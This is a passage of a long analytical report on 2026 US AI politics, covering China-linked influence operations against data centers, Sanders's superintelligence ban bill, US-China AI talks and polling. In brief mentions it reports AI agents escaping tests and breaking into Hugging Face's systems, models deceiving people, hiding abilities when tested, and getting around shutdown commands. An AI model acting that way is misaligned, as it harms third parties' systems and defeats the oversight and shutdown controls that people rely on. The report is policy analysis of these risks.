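On the same day as Cotton's letter, OpenAI published better evidence in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It could read what the operators typed, including reports on their own work, so it knew far more about them than someone who sees only their posts.

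OpenAI called one operation "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, used software to hide their location and asked ChatGPT for English comments that they could post while posing as ordinary Americans. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, in which power plants compete for payments to be available when demand is high. The message was that data centers were raising household bills. Fake accounts on X posted the material next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also asked for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write, and drew up plans for believable accounts that Facebook would not detect.

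The other operation, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly attacked Trump's trade policy and American dominance in technology. The users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi. Their vocabulary suggested a connection to China's police, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. OpenAI thought the people behind Data Center Bandwagon worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

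These findings establish that people linked to China posted covertly about data centers, but not that China's national leaders ordered it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, went further than OpenAI when it wrote that the operation revealed "Beijing" testing its messages (FDD 2026).

FDD's concern is still reasonable, because China-linked accounts have targeted American industrial projects before. In 2022 they posed as Texans to stir up opposition to a planned plant for processing rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. OpenAI cites the same case and notes that the network later attacked two other mining companies. A government that tried this to protect its position in rare earths might well try it again with AI.

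OpenAI judged that the operations had achieved almost nothing and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". It placed them in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of how far an influence operation spreads, because the posts stayed on one platform and most got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition to them, so its finding that the operations failed is more credible than a finding of success would have been.

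OpenAI does not mention Sanders, his panel, the moratorium bill or the risk of extinction. The operators also generated the data center posts during the winter, months before the panel, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story.

### The second report and the charge of unwitting help

On June 29 Lyman published a sequel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign-Linked Political Group Campaigns Against American AI Data Centers Across 14 States* (2026). It is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American party that Lyman describes as Singham's political arm. He found its members in 21 local campaigns against data centers, where they knocked on doors, gathered signatures and filled council meetings. He linked these campaigns to ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four abandoned or rejected projects. By his count,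 the campaigns delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion in investment.

The activity seems well documented, but the dollar figure makes the party look more powerful than the evidence supports. Lyman reached it by adding up the full value of five projects, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute explains. More than half comes from a $12 billion project in DeForest, Wisconsin, where other residents also organised against the plan. Another $3.6 billion comes from a project near Tucson, which the developers moved outside the city after the council rejected it 7–0. In Monterey Park, California, about 86% of voters approved the permanent ban, and the party's Los Angeles branch was one of six partners in the coalition behind it. The PSL won 167,772 votes nationwide in the 2024 presidential election, so it could not have produced such majorities alone.

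Lyman wrote that he did not mean to question the sincerity of Americans who oppose data centers. He argued that foreign-aligned groups can amplify and redirect real opposition, and asked for openness about who pays for the campaigns. This claim is more modest and much easier to defend than the one he made about the panel.

On July 4, Rosen connected OpenAI's findings to Sanders in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that China was benefiting from the "unwitting assistance" of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, and that its covert efforts made Sanders's own efforts "even more reprehensible". He acknowledged that the Chinese campaign seemed to have had little effect.

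Someone who helps China without knowing it is not coordinating with China, so the word "unwitting" makes Rosen's charge a complaint about the results of Sanders's policy. A moratorium might benefit China, as Democratic and Republican senators have argued, but that would be equally true if no Chinese account had posted about data centers.

### The investigations of Singham

The government did investigate Singham. On the day of Lyman's second report, Fox News' *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* (Nomani, 2026) reported that a federal grand jury in Manhattan was examining alleged financial crimes. According to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (2026), the case began with possible violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. Neither article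 connects the investigation to Sanders.

In July a House committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, a New York nonprofit that Singham funds. In a statement that did not mention AI, the People's Forum (2026) called the subpoena "a new McCarthyism" and a punishment for its positions on Gaza, immigration and Cuba. Singham and the groups he has supported deny taking direction from the Chinese government, and prosecutors had charged none of them as of around September, when The Daily Wire published *No Kings Network Exposed as Major Force Behind Data Center Flock Opposition*. Proof that Singham acted for Beijing would greatly strengthen the case that CodePink's campaign was a foreign operation. Showing a link to Sanders's event would still require separate evidence, and none of these investigations seems to have produced any by early December 2026.

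### Whether it changed opinion

The largest later finding came from X. In late August, the company said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted on American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X did not report how many people had seen the posts.

Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, criticised politicians for inflating the number of accounts from 200 to 200,000. She studied such networks for years at the now-closed Stanford Internet Observatory and holds that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In 2022 she and her colleagues examined six covert networks from China and Iran that had targeted the American midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence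 campaigns at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the network that X found in 2026 and concluded that it had essentially no audience.

Meanwhile, opposition to data centers was growing fast. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. A poll for Heatmap, a climate news site, found an even steeper rise, from just over four in ten the previous autumn to more than seven in ten. More than half of the respondents held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. People's own electricity bills and construction near their homes are much likelier causes of the opposition than posts that almost nobody read.

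Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had followed opposition to data centres on several platforms for a year without finding organised or large-scale foreign influence, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Samm Sacks, a scholar of technology in the United States and China, thought that Chinese state media were probably exploiting stories already present in America rather than planting them. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, agreed, telling reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

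Some doubt remains because researchers can't measure activity they haven't found. Linvill told NPR that "we haven't found much", but he could not rule out that China was secretly paying American influencers. DiResta points out that X used to give outside researchers data on the accounts it removed and no longer does. Outsiders are now less able to look for a successful operation, so the lack of evidence for one is less conclusive.

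### Whether the panel was part of an operation

The case against the panel depends on shared conclusions and timing. Chinese state media criticised data centers, Sanders wanted to halt their construction, and a month after introducing his bill he invited two scholars who appear in Chinese state media. Such overlaps are evidence of coordination only if they would be much less likely without it, and these would not be. Millions of Americans oppose data centers and many prominent scientists fear superintelligence, so some of them will inevitably say things that a Chinese outlet also says.

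The overlaps are weak evidence that Beijing secretly helped arrange the panel, because they would be likely even if it had not. As an illustration, someone might initially put the chance that Beijing helped at 1%. If it did, the chance of finding overlaps like these might be 95%, and if it did not, perhaps 80%. Finding them should then raise the estimate only to about 1.2%. A secret payment to the organisers might be 100 times likelier if the charge were true, so proof of one, such as a bank record, would raise the estimate to about 50% and matter more than a long list of similar opinions.

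None of the accusers has published evidence of an influence operation, such as payments, instructions to the guests, or hidden contacts between Chinese officials and Sanders's staff. The known facts have a simpler explanation. Tegmark, Xue and Zeng already knew one another's work and had supported the same statement on superintelligence, so they were natural choices for a discussion of extinction with American and Chinese scientists. Sanders also announced the event in advance and streamed it live, which would be unusual for a covert operation.

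China may still have welcomed the panel. Xue's institute publicised it, and calls for cooperation suit Chinese diplomacy. A foreign government can benefit from an event without organising it, just as Chinese companies might benefit when a Wisconsin town council rejects a data center.

Sanders does not seem to have answered the charge directly. His office did not reply to the Free Beacon in April, and neither he nor Ocasio-Cortez responded to Fox News about Lyman's report in May, according to a copy of the story on the radio station WHMI's website. He defended talking to Chinese people by saying that Trump was also meeting Xi, but that did not explain how the panel came about. He could have weakened the accusation by saying who suggested the two guests and whether anyone in China helped to arrange their appearance.

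Several groups named in Lyman's first report told The Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that two "cells" were working for China against his planned data center. He accused one, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, of receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in earlier years. A senior partner at the other, a political consultancy, said that no government paid for its posts.

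### The accusers' interests

Other accusers besides O'Leary had money at stake. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, which works in digital assets and AI infrastructure. Michigan Public reports that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory have direct or indirect investments in AI. Elon Musk owns X, and his AI business also depends on data centers. Industry groups made the same accusation, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). These financial interests don't make the accusers' evidence false, and OpenAI's holds up well, but they help explain why weak evidence about data centers spread so easily.

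The industry was also paying to influence opinion. Build American AI, whose leader, Nathan Leamer, had attacked the panel, paid social media influencers to praise AI and "stoke fears about China". According to Domino Theory, Taylor Lorenz reported this for WIRED and wrote that many viewers probably did not realise they were watching political messages from corporate interests. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the main trade association for data centers has set up advocacy groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia.

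Unlike a foreign government posing as Texans, an American company has a right to argue for its interests. But hiding the sponsor misleads viewers in both cases. Lyman wants communities to know who funds the organisations that take part in decisions about data centers. By that standard, an influencer paid by Build American AI to warn about China should disclose the payment. The standard also applies to the panel's allies. The Free Beacon reported that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which paid the salary of an NBC reporter who covered OpenAI.

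Blaming China may not help the AI industry. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that telling hundreds of millions of sceptical Americans "Your opinions were paid for by the CCP" was a poor political message. It would do nothing for people worried about their electricity bills and would give them reason to feel insulted.

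## Diplomacy and legislation after the panel, May to December 2026

On May 11, twelve days after the panel, Sanders issued a statement with three requests for Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Beijing. He asked them to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour, to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective", and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

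Outsiders could easily tell whether the leaders had let scientists meet or had started negotiating a treaty. The request for safe models is less specific. "Safe and effective" is the standard American regulators apply to new drugs, but Sanders did not say who would test the models or what would count as passing.

Sanders mentioned the panel in his statement but did not claim that it had put AI on the agenda. He welcomed "the news" that the two governments planned to discuss the risks. Before the panel took place, the press had already reported that AI was likely to come up. Nobody has published evidence that the panel changed what either government did.

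### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's state visit lasted from May 13 to 15, according to Fudan University (2026). On the flight home, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips (The Next Web, *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*). Asked which guardrails, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and added that the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together" on them. The two countries had no standard guardrails apart from the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons.

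The leaders signed nothing, and Salát notes in *Much Ado About Nothing* that they did not issue a joint statement or hold a joint press conference either. Without an agreed text, neither government could hold the other to any commitment. Salát thinks the most important result was that the meeting took place at all.

The summit led to plans for a Board of Trade, but the board seems to be meant for "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Fudan University was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Both can be right, because the two governments can have a framework for talks without having agreed on anything yet.

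China had its own reason to want such talks. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an expert forum from Stanford's DigiChina, described a fear in Beijing that American companies would build very capable hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed to attacks that China could not match. The contributor thought this gave Beijing "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also expected Beijing to speed up its own work on AI agents.

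This motive differs from the panel's. An agreement on cyberattacks could satisfy a government worried about American hacking tools without requiring it to give up superintelligence or let anyone inspect its data centers.

### Washington in September

In July, Sanders responded "better late than never" to a report of plans for US–China talks on AI. Xi came to Washington on a state visit in the week of September 21. That Tuesday, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said he would rename the technology "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

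The meeting with Xi still produced more than the one in May. The United States announced a dialogue on AI with the Chinese government and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Through the channel, US officials could quickly tell them it was an accident and share technical details to help stop the agent. The escapes during the summer's tests made such a case easy to imagine. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the message would help only if the other side could check some of it.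 The channel also would do nothing to prevent the accident.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the official accounts differed. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent described a third agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

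If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It may also set a weaker requirement for each decision. The Lima understanding requires humans to keep *control* of the decision, while a person can be "involved" by approving whatever a machine recommends. Both governments published the Lima understanding in their own accounts of that meeting, which makes it harder to deny later than an agreement only one side has described.

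| Meeting | Scientists share information and set red lines | Safe and effective models | Treaty banning superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No agreement announced | Trump mentioned "standard guardrails" | No progress announced |
| Washington, September | An official dialogue and an incident channel, with no known role for independent scientists | The channel deals with failures after they happen | No progress announced |
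| Shenzhen, November | No agreement announced | "Joint guardrails", without details | Only a Chinese reference to human control |

Sanders came closest to what he wanted on information sharing. Officials who exchange accident reports may eventually need scientists to interpret them, and could come to agree on which behaviours are dangerous. He got almost nothing on the treaty. An AI that nobody could control would violate China's principle of human control, but Xue's committee had already called for human control of AI in its 2021 ethical norms, so Beijing conceded nothing new by repeating it.

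### From company pledges to a ban

Over the summer Sanders turned to what the United States could do alone. In August he wrote to the AI companies, citing their promises to pause or stop development if it became too dangerous, and told them "that moment is here." According to the letter, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause or delay new models whenever it could no longer follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any AI whose critical risks it could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

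The companies could easily disagree, because each of these pledges let the company judge whether the moment had come. Some of Sanders's evidence was also weaker than he suggested. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*, the letter cited Stanford work in which AI helped create viruses never seen in nature. Those viruses infect bacteria. In a later press release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders took such work as proof that AI could help make weapons that kill tens of millions of people. The work is a reason to worry about such weapons, but a virus that spreads among people is much harder to design.

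That release, dated September 3, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's partner on the bill was Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In May he had called for a ban by treaty, but he now wanted an American law that would not depend on other countries.

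### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind of system.

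The panel was worried about AI that would far outperform people, but the word "match" in the summary's definition would extend the ban to AI that only equals people across most tasks. The industry calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and it may already exist. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, the summary's definition would permanently ban a product that people were already using. A Roll Call report and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story (Cappelletti, 2026), cover the version that the sponsors unveiled on September 23. Both mention only systems that *exceed* human ability, which would be a narrower ban.

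Both parts of the definition depend on what a system can do, whatever its goals are, so a regulator would only have to measure its abilities. This avoids part of the problem Krueger described on the panel, that developers cannot reliably check whether a system has the goals they intended. Measuring abilities would still be difficult, because a model may not show all of them when it detects that it is being tested.

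Roll Call reported that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Existing models can deceive people, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5, so this provision could cover more systems than the ban on superintelligence itself unless the sponsors set a high threshold for each characteristic. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

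The ban is stricter than the conditional one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar made theirs permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it even if researchers solved alignment.

### The pause and how the government would enforce it

Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. A board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice. After the pause, a company would have to send the department its plans before developing an advanced model, and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor models throughout their existence, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands.

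A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government forces it to dissolve.

Under this proposal, the government would have to approve a model before anyone could use it. That would be a much more direct safety measure than Sanders's data center moratorium, and it matches the comparison with drugs that the panel's argument needed. Tegmark had compared AI with sandwiches, and Casar said in the September 3 release that it was "less regulated than the average food truck".

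The pause has no fixed end and could last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security began full operations in March 2003, four months after Congress created it, but it was formed from 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have far less to build on. It would then have to write rules for a technology whose developers disagree about how to test it, while companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake challenged those rules in court. A president who opposed the law could also delay the department, but that would extend the pause, so both supporters and opponents of the law would have an incentive to get the department running.

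The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop anyone from building it. But the domestic pause would start without any such agreement. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause on those terms. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...". That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it does not explain why the United States should stop before China does.

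Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. These few endorsements are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

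Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that he wanted "a more measured approach". He had moved closer to Sanders on diplomacy. In April he had stressed talking to Beijing from a position of strength, but in a September 2 op-ed he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, who had preferred to "steer" AI when he appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February, now said the country urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders had requested nothing as specific as inspections in May.

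The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it to try again.

### Sanders and Bannon

On the panel, Tegmark had joked about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition". On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference that aimed to get Congress to act faster on AI, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026). *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders called regulating AI neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke after him and used language much like Sanders's own, saying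 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

The coalition exists, at least as a shared complaint about the power of technology companies. Bannon had also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the conference is weak evidence that the alliance formed on its own, because Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised it.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed completely on the subject of the April panel. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. According to Curi, Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, before turning to domestic regulation. He would allow China "no chips" and "no free ride off American technology".

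Their policies overlap more than this suggests, since Sanders's data center bill would also stop exports of AI hardware to China. But Sanders would lift the ban if China passed comparable laws, which gives Beijing a reason to pass them. Bannon offers China nothing in return for restraint, so his version might slow it down but could not persuade it to stop.

Bannon cannot vote for a bill, so support within Congress is a better test of the coalition. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the conference. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on the day of the conference, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. Senators from both parties were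 therefore willing to regulate AI, but they were not uniting to support Sanders's ban or his treaty.

### The private Senate briefing

Sanders also wrote to senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" and invited them to a private briefing on September 16, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, Sanders cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Curi did not mention the April panel as a reason for the briefing.

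The briefing took place. A week later Cappelletti reported that Sanders had "hosted colleagues for a briefing with experts", but named neither the speakers nor the senators who came. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Fox Business interviewed Tegmark after what it called "a bipartisan Senate briefing". Tegmark said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. He was due to speak at the briefing, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

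The briefing differed from April's panel in ways that could have made it more useful. Senators at a private meeting can ask basic questions or admit to being worried without giving opponents a video clip. Cotra could describe a real failure she had investigated. None of the announced speakers was Chinese, so the objection to April's guests would not apply. But one weakness remained, because Sanders again chose the speakers, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

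Legislation did not quickly follow the briefing. Before it, senators from both parties had been close to introducing a separate AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on that bill had stalled by September 29, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. That day, House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

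### What Americans told pollsters

Tegmark's other political claim on the panel was that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone as an opponent except the 5% in his institute's 2025 poll who supported unregulated development. That includes people with no opinion and people who wanted some regulation but may not object to superintelligence itself.

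A later poll shows how misleading this kind of subtraction can be. In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked adults about the pace of AI, and published the results as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and the remaining 28% thought neither or did not answer. Tegmark's method would count 92% of Americans as against faster development, because it would include that 28%.

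The 64% is still a clear majority, and it included most Democrats and most Republicans. The same share wanted superintelligence held back in the institute's own poll, although that poll asked a different question. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and the result in its title held for all five. It also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

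Tegmark was therefore right that people in both parties are worried, but his number was about 30 percentage points too high if it was meant to measure opposition. People who are "somewhat" concerned about extinction may still reject a pause if they expect it to eliminate jobs or help China. Much of the concern is also about things other than extinction. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Cappelletti, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. None of these figures measures support for a treaty with China, which Sanders had asked for at the panel.

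### The frontier AI bills in December

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Backers | Regulator | What sets it apart |
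|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | New cabinet department | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until rules exist |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Commerce Department | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Includes one Republican | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions that affect third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

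Sanders and Casar would stop development until the government had rules. The other proposals would let companies keep developing models in the meantime. A slow regulator would delay development under Sanders's bill and releases under Schiff's, but under the other two it might leave a dangerous model in use.

Schiff's bill comes closest to Sanders's requirement that the government approve a model before release. But it might not have prevented the worst incidents of the summer, because the agents escaped during tests rather than through products on sale. The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly, since evaluators working inside a company could check whether a test was properly isolated, and liability would give the company a financial reason to check too. The Act also comes closest of the three proposals to a pause, because it includes a power to limit the growth of capabilities,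 but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, Common Dreams reported. Their milder bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance on deploying AI agents safely.

### Trump's changing statements

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump's statements changed from month to month. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by his national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.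 He had spoken of "joint guardrails" with Xi, but on November 19 Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Cappelletti reported that Sanders thought Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown. Trump's statements are more consistent than they look if his main concern is America's lead over China. In that case, he would reject a domestic pause, which would slow only American companies, but might accept a limit that bound China equally and that American inspectors could check. Neither leader had publicly proposed such a limit by early December.
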